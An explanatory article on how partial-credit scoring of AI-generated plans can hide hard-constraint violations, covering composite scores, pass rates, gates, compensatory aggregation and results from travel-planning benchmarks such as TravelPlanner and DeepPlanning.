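# Partial-credit scoring of AI-generated plans and the hard-constraint violations it can hide

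## What is partial credit for a plan, and what makes a constraint hard?

Partial credit means giving points to a plan that meets some but not all of its requirements. Teachers use it to mark exams, and researchers use it to test how well AI models plan. A plan here is a proposed course of action, such as a travel itinerary, a staff rota, a shopping list or a delivery schedule. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, write such plans from requests in ordinary language. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests them on more than 30 kinds of planning task, including timetables, hiring plans and the dispatch of electric power. The 31 tasks in *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) are built from paid consulting projects in operations research, the mathematical study of decisions such as routing and staffing.

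Requests of this sort rarely have a single right answer. No answer key could list every acceptable vegetarian meal plan below 1,800 calories, for example. In *The Ability of Large Language Models to Evaluate Constraint-Satisfaction in Agent Responses*, Madmoni, Zait and colleagues (2024) therefore propose that evaluators list the constraints in the request and test the reply against each one before giving a score. This works best when the requirements are objective, such as "three days" or "no meat", rather than vague, such as "a short trip with a small budget".

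### From request to score

Suppose two people ask a model to plan a three-day trip by train. They have $1,500 and cannot spend more. The model replies with a page of prose that names the trains, a hotel, restaurants and museums, with times and prices.

Before software can test that page, a parser has to turn it into structured data, a record with a separate field for each price, place and starting time. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, made up of trips and shopping carts. It uses a second language model to parse the itineraries. *VeriTrip* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) has the planning model submit structured data itself, and does not further assess a plan that the software cannot read.

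The record then goes to the checkers, which are programs or models that each decide whether a plan meets a given requirement. To check a spending limit, a checker finds the prices, adds them up and compares the total with the limit. Madmoni and colleagues insist on adding up the numbers because a plan may open with a line such as "here is a 2,000-calorie meal plan" and then go over 2,000. A checker enforces the rule in its code, which may differ from the rule in the request. For example, Xu and colleagues' sample code for a $2,000 budget adds up transport, hotel and ticket costs, and passes any total up to $3,000, one and a half times the budget.

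A checker can be a language model or ordinary code. Zhao and colleagues have a language model read each plan against a checklist, while Zhang and colleagues use only code once the itinerary is in structured form.

For the train trip, imagine ten checks and a budget checker with no such tolerance. The prices in the plan come to $620 for train tickets, $480 for two hotel nights, $390 for meals, $150 for admissions and $80 for local transport, or $1,720 in all. The checkers return this:

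| No. | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outbound and return trains run on the dates given | Pass |
| 2 | The hotel booking covers both nights | Pass |
| 3 | The room sleeps two | Pass |
| 4 | Each day lists its transport, meals and activities | Pass |
| 5 | No two activities overlap | Pass |
| 6 | Each museum is open at the planned hour | Pass |
| 7 | The schedule leaves enough time to get from stop to stop | Pass |
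| 8 | The total cost is at most $1,500 | **Fail: total $1,720, over the limit by $220** |
| 9 | No restaurant appears twice | Pass |
| 10 | At least one meal is a local speciality | Pass |

The text beside the failed check is an error message that shows which requirement failed and where, and in this case also by how much.

Finally, an aggregation rule turns the ten results into a score. If every check has the same weight, the plan earns nine tenths of the points, a score of 0.9.

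### Hard constraints and soft criteria

Checks 8 and 9 count equally in that score, but failing them has different consequences. Eating at the same restaurant twice makes a couple's holiday slightly duller, but they cannot take a $1,720 trip at all if they have only $1,500.

A hard constraint is a requirement whose violation makes a plan unacceptable, however good the rest is. A soft criterion is a quality that a planner wants more of but may trade against other qualities. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how ordinary users state such requirements to a planning model, gives the example of a manager drawing up a rota. The rule that a worker can take only one shift at a time is a hard constraint, while giving workers two consecutive days off is a preference, so a rota without them may still be the best one available.

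The distinction is older than language models. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, added it to PDDL, the standard language in which researchers describe problems to planning programs. A valid plan must satisfy all the goals and all the strong, or hard, constraints, and they call such a plan feasible. Each soft constraint, or preference, carries a numerical penalty, and feasible plans with lower total penalties rank higher. In one of their examples, three preferences have penalties of 10, 5 and 1. A plan that breaks the preferences worth 5 and 1 has a total penalty of 6, so it ranks above a plan that breaks those worth 10 and 1, which has a total of 11.

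Both of those plans are still valid. The rules of the language treat a preference as true in every state, so breaking one can never invalidate a plan. Raising a penalty from 10 to 10,000 would move a plan far down the ranking but would not make it infeasible. A constraint is hard if violating it disqualifies the plan, and being important is not enough to make it hard.

How easily a constraint can be checked doesn't determine whether it is hard. A computer can easily count the museums in an itinerary, but most travellers would happily accept one fewer. A guest's gluten sensitivity, Lee and colleagues' example of a strict rule in the kitchen, stays strict even if the recipe is vague about its ingredients. Hard constraints can also be more than physical limits. Gerevini and Long allow for legal rules and operating procedures that every valid plan must respect, even though breaking them is physically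 possible.

Often the person who makes the request decides whether a constraint is hard. The couple said they could not spend more than $1,500, so that limit is hard. If they had asked for a trip "around $1,500, if possible", the limit would have been soft, and spending an extra $220 on a better hotel might have been reasonable.

In the table, checks 1 to 8 represent hard constraints and checks 9 and 10 represent soft criteria. Variety and local flavour come in degrees, so a yes-or-no check needs a cut-off, here "no restaurant twice" for variety and "at least one meal" for local flavour. Gerevini and Long accepted the same simplification in PDDL3.0, the first version of their language, which records whether a preference holds but not how nearly it holds.

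Some systems use a different kind of checker for each type. Lee and colleagues send hard constraints to a model checker, a program that searches every possible course of the plan for a breach of a logical rule. A language model judges the soft ones. (The "model" in "model checker" is a formal description of the plan and has nothing to do with language models.)

### Scores, pass rates and gates

The 0.9 is a composite score, one number made by combining several checks or qualities, usually by a weighted average. If *x* is the result of a check, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and *w* is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1, then

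```
composite score = sum of (w × x) over all checks
```

With ten weights of 0.1 and one failure, this gives 0.9. Published rules are often more elaborate. Zhang and colleagues score an itinerary on eight dimensions of common sense, including opening hours and correct cost arithmetic. A plan earns one eighth of a point for each dimension in which it passes every check. A separate score for the user's personal requirements is 1 if the plan meets them all and 0 otherwise, and the composite is the average of the two scores. An itinerary that fails only one common-sense dimension would get 0.875 for common sense and 1 for personal requirements, for a composite of about 0.94.

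Evaluators normally test a model on many plans and can summarise the results in two ways. Let *n* be the number of checks that apply to a plan and *k* the number it passes.

```
constraint-level pass rate = (sum of k over all plans) / (sum of n over all plans)

plan-level pass rate       = (number of plans with k = n) / (number of plans)
```

The constraint-level rate is the share of individual checks passed across all plans. The plan-level rate is the share of plans that passed every check. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) called these the micro and macro pass rates, and later benchmarks have kept the names. If four plans with ten checks each pass 10, 9, 9 and 8 of them, the constraint-level rate is 36 out of 40, or 90%. The plan-level rate is 25%, because only one plan passed every check.

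When a published score pools checks across plans, plans with more checks have more influence, so a plan with twenty checks counts twice as much as a plan with ten. An evaluator can avoid this by calculating the fraction of checks each plan passes and averaging those fractions. The two methods agree when every plan has the same number of checks.

The rates also depend on which checks go into *n*. Evaluators often compute them for one kind of check at a time, as Xu and colleagues do for hard constraints, with a separate measure for preferences. When *n* covers only the hard constraints, the plan-level rate is the share of feasible plans, provided that the checkers cover every hard constraint and make no mistakes. When *n* also includes soft criteria or a quality target, the rate is stricter than feasibility. Zhao and colleagues' "All-pass" measure is stricter in this way because their checklists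 can require a plan to reach the best possible solution where one exists, so a usable but second-best plan fails.

A gate is a scoring rule that gives zero credit, or no quality score, to a plan that breaks a hard constraint:

```
gated score = quality score   if the plan passes every hard check
            = 0               otherwise
```

Wang and colleagues use a rule of this form. They measure a solution's quality against the one human experts delivered to the original client, where 1 means as good as the experts' solution, and they give every infeasible solution 0. *ORAgentBench* (2026), another benchmark of operations-research tasks, also gives no credit for a task if the solution violates a hard operational constraint.

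A scoring rule can combine gates with partial credit. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), a set of simulated banking tasks, gives a model credit for the share of the weighted requirements it meets, but sets the credit to zero if the model fails a mandatory one. A model that misses only an optional requirement keeps the rest of its points. Under such a rule, with checks 1 to 8 mandatory, the train trip's score would drop from 0.9 to 0. If its only failure had been a repeated restaurant, it would still score 0.9.

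### One plan, two correct results

Without a gate, an evaluator can report both a score of 0.9 and a plan-level verdict of fail for the same trip. Both are correct, because the score measures partial credit and the verdict records whether the plan as a whole passes.

The score of nine out of ten is an accurate count of the requirements the plan met. The verdict is about whether the couple can use the plan, and they cannot because they are $220 short. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) runs nine checks on each group itinerary, covering transport, lodging, scheduling and costs, and counts the plan as valid only if it passes all of them. The train trip fails one check, so it would not count as valid.

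Neither result can replace the other. If the trip had cost $1,450 but sent the couple to the same restaurant twice, it would also have scored 0.9, and they could still have taken it. A plan that failed all ten checks would get the same "fail" as the plan that failed one, though the second may need only a cheaper hotel. Several benchmarks publish both results for this reason. Zhao and colleagues report "All-pass" alongside "Avg-pass", the fraction of the checklist that a plan satisfies, which they describe as a measure of partial progress. Zhang and colleagues report their composite score alongside a stricter "case accuracy", which is 1 for a perfect itinerary and 0 for any other, so the itinerary with a composite score of 0.94 has a case accuracy of 0.

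The difficulty starts when someone takes the answer to one question for the answer to the other. Suppose an evaluator treats every plan that scores 0.8 or more as good. The train trip scores well above 0.8, so it counts as good, and nobody notices its cost unless they read the result of check 8. This is a hidden violation, meaning a breach of a hard constraint in a plan whose composite score is above the level taken as good.

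## How can a plan that breaks a hard requirement still score highly?

In a weighted average, a failed check can take away only the points assigned to it. Suppose a plan breaks constraint *k*, which has a weight of w_k. Its result on that check is 0, and the other checks can contribute at most the sum of their own weights. Since all the weights add up to 1, the composite score *S* has a ceiling:

```
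S ≤ 1 − w_k
```

The violation therefore lowers the score by at most w_k, however much it harms the traveller. On the couple's train trip, that is 0.1. A plan that breaks several constraints loses the sum of their weights. If the couple's plan also included a closed museum, it would score 0.8 and still meet the evaluator's threshold for a good plan.

*AsymmetryZero* (2026), a framework for turning experts' preferences into graded tests, passes a task when its weighted sum reaches a set threshold. Under such a rule, a plan can break constraint *k* and still pass if w_k is no larger than 1 minus the threshold. Preventing this with weights alone would require giving every hard constraint a weight larger than that. With a threshold of 0.8, each would need more than 0.2, and at most four constraints can have that much. The train trip has eight hard constraints, so its threshold would have to be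 above 0.875.

A check's weight may also depend more on how the evaluator groups the checks than on the harm a failure would do. In the composite score that Zhang and colleagues use for itineraries, a plan loses a sixteenth of the total for failing one dimension of common sense and half for missing any of the user's personal requirements. It therefore loses far more for booking a hotel without the washing machine the user asked for than for arriving at a museum after closing time. Zhang and colleagues warn that one critical failure, such as a budget overrun or a scheduling conflict, can invalidate a plan with a high composite score.

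### Points for easy checks

Each check that an evaluator adds to an equally weighted list reduces how much failing any other check lowers the score. Suppose the evaluator of the train trip adds ten checks that almost any plan would pass, for example that the itinerary names the destination, numbers the days and gives prices in dollars. The trip is still $220 too expensive, but it now passes 19 checks out of 20 and scores 0.95. With forty such checks instead of ten, it would score 0.98.

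Rubrics can easily end up mostly rewarding what an answer includes, because it is easier to list what a good answer should contain than everything that could go wrong with it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 rubric items for 500 prompts and found that most of the weight went to items that reward an answer for containing something. There were about 26 items per prompt, so if they were weighted equally, each would be worth less than 4% of the score. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) points out that violating the few items about what an answer must avoid lowers the score only a little, and that the listed weights of these items understate their role. A spending limit is this kind of requirement, since it is something the plan must not exceed.

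Credit for format can also inflate a plan's score. Xie and colleagues report a "delivery rate", which measures how often a model delivers a final plan within a limited number of steps. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) counts a plan as delivered if it is in the required data format and arrives within 30 steps. Both publish the rate separately, so it does not affect a composite score. If an evaluator instead gave delivery a weight of 0.2 in the composite and divided the other 0.8 among the ten checks, the overspent train trip would rise to 0.92, and a delivered plan that failed all ten checks would still get 0.2.

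A plan can earn credit for requirements that don't apply to it. For example, a checker for flight connections has nothing to examine on a train trip, but the plan still gets credit if the checker returns "pass" by default. Whether this happens depends on the denominator and on the checker's code. In *ChinaTravel* (2024), another benchmark of travel plans, the constraint-level rate for environmental constraints divides by the full list of checks for every plan, so the code has to return some result for each one. Its rate for logical constraints divides only by the number of those constraints that each plan has. Rupawalla avoids the problem in the banking tasks by spreading the weights over only the criteria that apply to an attempt.

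A plan can also earn credit by leaving things out. A blank itinerary has no overlapping activities, closed museums, rushed transfers or repeated restaurants, and it costs nothing. On the train trip's list, it would pass checks 5 to 9 and score 0.5. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026), a set of 200 optimisation problems from business operations, guards against a related mistake. It counts replies that its software cannot read as infeasible and keeps them in the denominator, so they don't improve a model's score.

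### When breaking the limit raises the score

In all these cases the violation lowers the score, but by too little. A violation can also raise the score if whatever breaks the limit improves something else the score measures.

Suppose the evaluator now gives 70% of the weight to the ten checks and 30% to the hotel's guest rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. The hotel in the couple's plan costs $480 for two nights and is rated 0.9. Another hotel costs $260 and is rated 0.5. Choosing it would bring the cost of the trip down to exactly $1,500.

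| | Cheaper hotel | Better hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $1,500 | $1,720 |
| Checks passed | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Points from checks (× 0.7) | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Points from hotel rating (× 0.3) | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| **Score** | **0.85** | **0.90** |

The better hotel adds 0.12 points and the failed budget check subtracts 0.07, so the trip the couple cannot afford scores 0.05 higher. In general, breaking constraint *k* raises the score whenever the weighted gain in quality is larger than w_k. Since the budget check is pass or fail, the plan loses the same 0.07 points however far it goes over budget. A $3,000 trip with a hotel rated 1.0 would score 0.93, more than either of the others.

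*When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026) reports a case with real planners, for a three-day trip to Virginia Beach with a spending cap of $1,789. One method's plan cost $1,838 at the 90% level of the cost estimate, $49 over the cap. Its utility, which gives equal weight to the quality of the itinerary and the convenience of the budget plan, was 0.58. The best plan within the cap had a utility of only 0.19. If an evaluator had included a pass-or-fail budget check in this measure, the check would have needed more than 28% of the total weight for the plan within the cap to score higher. This was a single request, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

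One system can also do better than another on quality but worse on feasibility. *TravelEval* (2026) compared two baseline approaches to travel planning. One led on utility and prioritized the user's preferences, while the other led on meeting constraints and on timing. An evaluator who weighted utility heavily enough could rank the first approach higher despite its weaker record on constraints.

### What an average over many plans can hide

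Pass rates across a batch of plans leave room for the same mistake. Suppose that each of *n* checks passes with probability *p* and that the results are independent, meaning that passing one check makes a plan neither more nor less likely to pass another. The probability of passing all of them is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

```
plan-level pass rate = p^n
```

If a plan faces 14 independent checks and has a 95% chance of passing each one, its chance of passing all of them is 0.95^14, or about 0.49. A set of such plans would score about 95% on individual constraints, even though about half the plans fail at least one. If each check passed 99% of the time, 87% of plans would pass everything, and at 90%, 23% would.

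Without independence, the plan-level rate can be higher or lower than this, but only within limits. Let *p* again be the share of plans that pass each check. A plan that passes every check must pass the first one, and only a share *p* of plans do that, so the plan-level rate cannot be higher than *p*. For the lower limit, count the failures. Each check fails on a share 1 − *p* of the plans. The share of plans with at least one failure is largest when no plan fails twice, and it is then *n*(1 − *p*). All other plans pass everything. The rate also cannot be negative, so

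```
max(0, 1 − n(1 − p))  ≤  plan-level pass rate  ≤  p
```

If each of 14 checks has a 95% pass rate, the share of plans that pass all 14 can be anywhere from 30% to 95%. Among 100 plans, 70 of the 1,400 check results are failures. If five plans fail every check, the other 95 pass them all, but if 70 plans fail one check each, only 30 plans pass them all. When some checks are harder than others, the lower limit is calculated the same way from the average pass rate, and the upper limit is the pass rate of the hardest check.

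The next table shows four imaginary systems that each write ten plans for the train trip. Every system passes 90 of its 100 checks. Checks 1 to 8 are hard constraints, as before, and 9 and 10 are soft criteria.

| System | Where the ten failures fall | Constraint-level rate | Plans that pass all ten checks | Feasible plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One plan fails every check | 90% | 90% | 90% |
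| B | Each plan fails a different check | 90% | 0% | 20% |
| C | Every plan goes over budget | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| D | Every plan repeats a restaurant | 90% | 0% | 100% |

System C never produces a trip the couple can take, and system D always does. Yet both have the same constraint-level rate and the same share of plans that pass all ten checks. Only a plan-level rate for the hard constraints alone shows the difference.

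The checks on a real plan may not be independent, which can raise or lower the plan-level pass rate. A model that misreads the travel dates may fail the train, hotel and opening-hours checks together. This concentrates the failures in a few plans and raises the rate. Competing requirements lower it. *Flex-TravelPlanner* (2025) gave models a budget first and then added local constraints, which apply to single parts of the trip. After the additions, plans that had been within budget often went over it, and fewer moved the other way. Tso and colleagues describe crew assignment as a problem in which any one constraint is easy to satisfy but all of them together are hard. The six models they tested found feasible solutions for an average of 0.8% of those tasks, against 83.3% for choosing a factory's product mix, where the constraints are more independent. They did not match the two kinds of task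 for difficulty, so competing constraints may explain only part of the gap.

Averaging composite scores over plans dilutes a violation a second time. In a batch of 100 plans with ten equally weighted checks each, one budget violation lowers the mean score by 0.001.

### Compensation and vetoes

Decision analysts studied this problem long before anyone used partial-credit scoring to grade language models. They call a scoring method compensatory if a large enough advantage on one quality can make up for a disadvantage on another. In *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, Munda and Nardo (2005) proved that the weights in a weighted sum are rates of exchange between qualities, not measures of their importance. Yet people who build the indexes that international organisations use to rank countries usually give more weight to what they think is more important.

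If quality *j* falls by one unit, the sum falls by w_j, and quality *r* has to rise by w_j / w_r to restore it. This ratio is the same however low *j* has already fallen, so *j* never becomes too low to make up for.

In the hotel example, the budget check has a weight of 0.07 and the hotel rating a weight of 0.3. Since 0.07 / 0.3 is about 0.23, a rating about 0.23 higher fully offsets going over budget. An evaluator who chose 0.07 because the budget seemed fairly important also set this trade-off, perhaps without meaning to.

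According to Munda and Nardo, the only consistent way to set weights for a weighted sum is to ask about trades. The analyst takes two options that differ in two qualities and adjusts one quality until the person has no preference between them. Here, the analyst would ask the couple how highly rated the hotel must be for them to accept a bill of $1,720. They have $1,500, so no rating is high enough, and there is no rate of exchange between hotel quality and cost. A very large weight can imitate a limit. If the budget check had more than half of the total weight, every affordable plan would score above every unaffordable one. But only one constraint can have more than half, and the trip has eight hard constraints.

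Rubric designers have run into the same problem. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, object that in a plain weighted sum, good results on additional criteria could offset failures on essential ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes that subtracting points for violations doesn't solve this, because an answer can regain the lost points by adding more content. That paper instead groups its criteria into dimensions and gives credit for a dimension only if the answer meets every criterion in it. It still adds up the dimensions, so one can make up for another, but fewer items can offset each other than if each criterion were scored separately.

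Compensation can also be partial. da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, sort methods into three classes:

- The arithmetic mean is fully compensatory, because the rate of exchange is constant.
- The geometric mean, which for *n* equally weighted results is the *n*th root of their product, is partially compensatory. The lower one result falls, the more the others must rise to make up for it.
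- The minimum, which takes the worst result as the score, is non-compensatory, because improving the other results cannot raise it.

The next table applies all three to the original ten checks on the $1,720 trip. The failed budget check returns 0 in the middle column and the limit divided by the cost (1,500 / 1,720, or about 0.87) in the last column.

| Method | Budget result 0 | Budget result 0.87 |
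|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.90 | 0.987 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.986 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.87 |

If the budget check scores 0, the geometric mean rejects the trip, but at 0.87 it is almost as lenient as the arithmetic mean. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues write that the geometric mean acts as a veto only at zero. They also warn that a floor set before averaging may not constrain the score afterwards. For example, an evaluator can give a failed budget check 0, but if the other nine checks score 1, the arithmetic mean is still 0.90.

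Using the lowest criterion score as the plan's score also has a drawback if soft criteria are included. A trip whose only fault is repeating a restaurant would also get 0, even though the couple could take it.

A veto treats criteria differently from one another. It is part of many of the ELECTRE methods, a family of procedures for comparing options that began with the work of the French analyst Bernard Roy in the 1960s. Bouyssou, in *Outranking Methods*, sets out the oldest version, ELECTRE I. It accepts that option *x* is at least as good as option *y* if two conditions hold:

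```
1. The criteria on which x is at least as good as y
   have a large enough share of the total weight.

2. On every other criterion, x is worse than y
   by less than that criterion's veto threshold.
```

The weights work like votes that count towards a majority, regardless of how large the lead is on each criterion. An option that is terrible on one criterion can therefore still win by leading on most of the others. The second condition guards against this.

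Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2010), in *Electre Methods*, give an example with four equally weighted criteria, each on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 8.125 |
| Option 2 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 8.100 |

The weighted average puts option 1 ahead because its three small leads outweigh one large deficit. Option 1 also has three quarters of the votes, which would be enough if the required majority were 70%. But it trails by 3.1 on the fourth criterion. Under ELECTRE with a veto threshold of 3, it therefore can't count as at least as good as option 2, however much it improves on the other three criteria.

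A veto of this kind is still not quite a hard constraint, because it compares two options with each other, while the couple's limit is fixed. If one trip costs $1,720 and another $1,750, neither necessarily vetoes the other, even though both are too expensive. ELECTRE Tri comes closer because it sorts options into categories by comparing them with fixed profiles, one of which could have a cost of $1,500. Someone still has to choose all these thresholds, and *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) cites an earlier warning that ELECTRE can be unreasonable to use if they are too subjective. That is less of a worry when the user has stated the limit in dollars.

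Most benchmarks also need a score for every option, and Figueira and colleagues say that the ELECTRE methods are unsuitable in that case. Evaluators who want a score can still use the veto without the rest of the method, which is roughly what the gates described earlier do.

### When compensation is reasonable

To decide whether a criterion should have a veto, Bouyssou imagines an option that is better than its rival on everything else but among the worst possible on that criterion, where the rival is among the best. If people would still accept the option as at least as good as its rival, the criterion needs no veto. Many couples would accept a wonderful trip with the same restaurant every night, but not one they have no money to pay for, so the budget would need a veto.

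Sometimes a budget passes the test too. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) deliberately treats a traveller's budget as a soft preference. Its planner scores how well a trip meets the traveller's other preferences, from −1 to 1, and subtracts a penalty for overspending. The penalty is almost zero for a trip 10% over budget, 0.2 for one 50% over, and 1 for one that doubles the budget. The couple's trip is about 15% over, so its penalty would be less than 0.2, and a better hotel might well offset it. This scoring suits a soft budget but not the couple's fixed limit.

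Some failures undermine the rest of the work, so it makes little sense to let points earned elsewhere offset them. *KWBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice problems in office work without being told to look for them, gives the example of a financial model with the wrong discount rate, the rate used to convert future money into today's value. Good writing can't make up for that error, because every conclusion drawn from the financial model may be wrong.

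Even among soft criteria, someone has to choose how much each one counts. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares two answers to a question about how to get to a campus. One gives two travel options and mentions the cost, and the other recommends a single option in a few words. With one set of weights the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30, and with another set it loses by the same margin. The rubric allows both sets, so the winner depends on how much detail the evaluator is willing to give up for brevity.

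## How large is the gap in published benchmarks?

In published results, the gap between the share of checks that plans pass and the share of plans that pass every check ranges from zero to about 90 percentage points. Systems that pass nearly the same share of checks can have very different gaps, depending on whether their failures are concentrated in a few plans or spread across many.

### TravelPlanner in 2024

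For TravelPlanner, Xie and colleagues assembled 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days and kept 1,000 for the final test. Twenty graduate students solved every request with a plan that passes all the checks, so no task is impossible. Xie and colleagues then reset each budget based on the cost of the student's plan, because the original budgets might have been too generous.

The checks come in two groups:

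- Eight "commonsense" constraints apply to every plan. It must use only places in the benchmark's database, include all key information, keep each day's activities in that day's city, follow a reasonable route, avoid conflicting means of transport, respect each hotel's minimum stay, and repeat no restaurant and no attraction.
- The "hard" constraints come from the user. They cover the budget, room rules such as "no smoking", the type of room, the cuisine and the means of transport. Easy requests set only a budget, and the others add more.

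The labels can mislead because "hard" here means only that the user asked for the constraint. A hotel's minimum stay is just as binding, since the hotel can refuse a shorter booking.

Xie and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, in two ways. In one it had to look up flights, hotels and restaurants itself, and in the other it received all the information it needed. For comparison they ran greedy search, a simple rule-based program that aims for the lowest cost. These are the results on the test set, in per cent:

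| | Greedy search | GPT-4-Turbo, finding the information | GPT-4-Turbo, given the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense checks passed | 72.0 | 63.3 | 80.6 |
| Plans that pass all commonsense checks | 0 | 2.0 | 15.2 |
| User-requirement checks passed | 52.4 | 10.5 | 44.3 |
| Plans that meet all user requirements | 31.8 | 5.5 | 23.1 |
| **Plans that pass everything** | **0** | **0.6** | **4.4** |

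Greedy search passed almost three quarters of the eight commonsense checks, but none of its plans passed all of them. GPT-4-Turbo, given the information it needed, passed four fifths of the checks, and 15.2% of its plans passed all eight.

A gap of that size is unsurprising. If each of eight independent checks passed 80.6% of the time, about 18% of plans would pass them all. The checks also varied widely in difficulty. GPT-4-Turbo never repeated an attraction, but it met the hotels' minimum stay in only 29% to 37% of plans, depending on the difficulty of the request, so at most about a third of its plans could pass all eight checks.

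The overall scores were also too low for many people to mistake the plans for good ones. GPT-4-Turbo passed only 44% of the checks on user requirements and kept to the budget in 25% to 37% of its plans. Hidden violations matter more when scores are high, as they are in later results.

### The same checks in 2026

*Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a trip into transport, lodging, meals and attractions. A language model plans each part separately. A coordinating step then compares the total cost with the budget, records combinations that fail and sends the parts back to be replanned. On TravelPlanner's 180 validation requests, 94.4% of the system's plans passed every check when it was given the information it needed, and 91.7% did when it had to find the information itself. GPT-4-Turbo's rates on the same requests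 in 2024 were 4.4% and 0.6%.

Much of this improvement comes from the program around the language model. When Yuan and colleagues asked a model directly for the plan under the same settings, only 0.6% of plans passed every check.

Their comparison with earlier systems also shows how little the constraint-level rate reveals by itself. Three of those systems passed about nine tenths of the commonsense checks:

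| System | Commonsense checks passed | Plans expected to pass all eight, if independent | Plans that passed all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Modulo | 89.2% | 40% | 40.6% |
| FAFT | 89.1% | 40% | 59.4% |
| llm-rwplanning | 90.0% | 43% | 90.0% |

LLM-Modulo pairs a language model with outside programs that check its drafts, and its gap is almost exactly the size that independent failures would produce. Llm-rwplanning has no gap. It passes the request to a solver, a program that searches for a plan satisfying a set of logical formulas, and returns a plan only if every commonsense constraint holds. It returned plans for 90% of the requests, and all of them passed all eight checks. Each missing plan counted as failing all eight, so the partial-credit score and the share of plans passing every check are both 90%.

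The largest gap in these results comes from ChinaTravel. On its easy tasks, LLM-Modulo passed 94.5% of the commonsense checks, but only 3.3% of its plans passed all of them. The system delivered plans for 56% of the requests, and the 94.5% probably counts only those plans. Even if the 3.3% is a share of all requests, only about 6% of the delivered plans passed every check.

### DeepPlanning

Zhang and colleagues released DeepPlanning in January 2026. It has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. For a travel task, the model uses nine tools to search a closed database of about 7,700 records, then writes an itinerary with a continuous schedule, itemised costs and a total.

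Zhang and colleagues built the tasks backwards from their solutions. They began with a departure city, a destination and a date, and added the user's requirements, such as a flight after 7 a.m. They then added obstacles that a model can discover only by looking, such as an attraction closed on the planned day, and adjusted the database until exactly one best solution remained.

The commonsense score has eight dimensions with 21 checkpoints:

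| Dimension | Checkpoints | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| Route | 3 | The trip has the right length, ends where it began and has no missing links between cities |
| Database | 4 | The hotels, attractions, restaurants and transport exist in the database |
| Structure | 4 | Each day has lodging where needed, meals and attractions |
| Time | 2 | Activities do not overlap, and transfers take a realistic time |
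| Opening hours | 3 | Attractions and restaurants are open at the planned time and on the planned day |
| Duration | 2 | Visits and meals are neither too short nor too long |
| Cost | 1 | The plan adds up its costs correctly |
| Diversity | 2 | Meals and attractions vary |

The other half of the composite is the personal score, which is all or nothing. A plan whose only failure is one commonsense dimension therefore scores 0.94, while a plan that misses one personal requirement scores at most 0.5. A spending limit in the request should fall under the personal score, because the commonsense dimension on cost tests only the arithmetic. So the composite hides overspending much less easily than a scheduling error. A plan with overlapping activities, a visit to a closed museum and a hotel that doesn't exist could still score 0.81.

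"Case accuracy" is the share of plans that are perfect on both scores. GPT-5.2-high and Claude-4.6-Opus led on travel in the Zhang and colleagues leaderboard of March 2026. Newer models have since replaced both, but the results for these two show most clearly how a composite score and a plan-level rate can disagree.

| Travel tasks | GPT-5.2-high | Claude-4.6-Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense score | 88.5 | 86.1 |
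| Personal score | 83.3 | 80.3 |
| **Composite** | **85.8** | **83.2** |
| **Case accuracy** | **35.0** | **61.5** |

GPT-5.2-high leads on all three partial scores by two to three points. Yet Claude-4.6-Opus produced perfect plans far more often.

Independent failures would not produce this result. If the eight dimensions and the personal score were independent, and each dimension had the same pass rate, then

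```
expected case accuracy = (commonsense score)^8 × personal score

GPT-5.2-high:     0.885^8 × 0.833 = 0.31
Claude-4.6-Opus:  0.861^8 × 0.803 = 0.24
```

GPT-5.2-high's actual 35.0% is close to its prediction. Claude-4.6-Opus's 61.5% is about two and a half times its prediction, which means its failures are heavily concentrated in the same plans.

GPT-5.2-high's published average commonsense score of 88.5 means that it failed 11.5% of the dimensions, or 92 per 100 plans. All of these failures were in the 65 plans per 100 that were imperfect, so those plans failed an average of 1.4 dimensions each. Claude-4.6-Opus failed more dimensions, 111 per 100 plans, but only 38.5 plans per 100 were imperfect, so those plans failed an average of 2.9 dimensions each.

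The same averages give the mean composite score of an imperfect plan. Since a perfect plan scores 1, GPT-5.2-high's imperfect plans must have averaged (0.858 − 0.350) / 0.650, or 0.78. Claude-4.6-Opus's imperfect plans averaged 0.56, so its failures were usually easier to see in the composite score.

A threshold of 0.8 would hide failures in at most 48.3% of GPT-5.2-high's plans and 18.8% of Claude-4.6-Opus's. To score above 0.8, an imperfect plan must meet every personal requirement and fail no more than three commonsense dimensions. The percentages are the shares of plans that meet every personal requirement but are still imperfect, calculated by subtracting case accuracy from the personal score.

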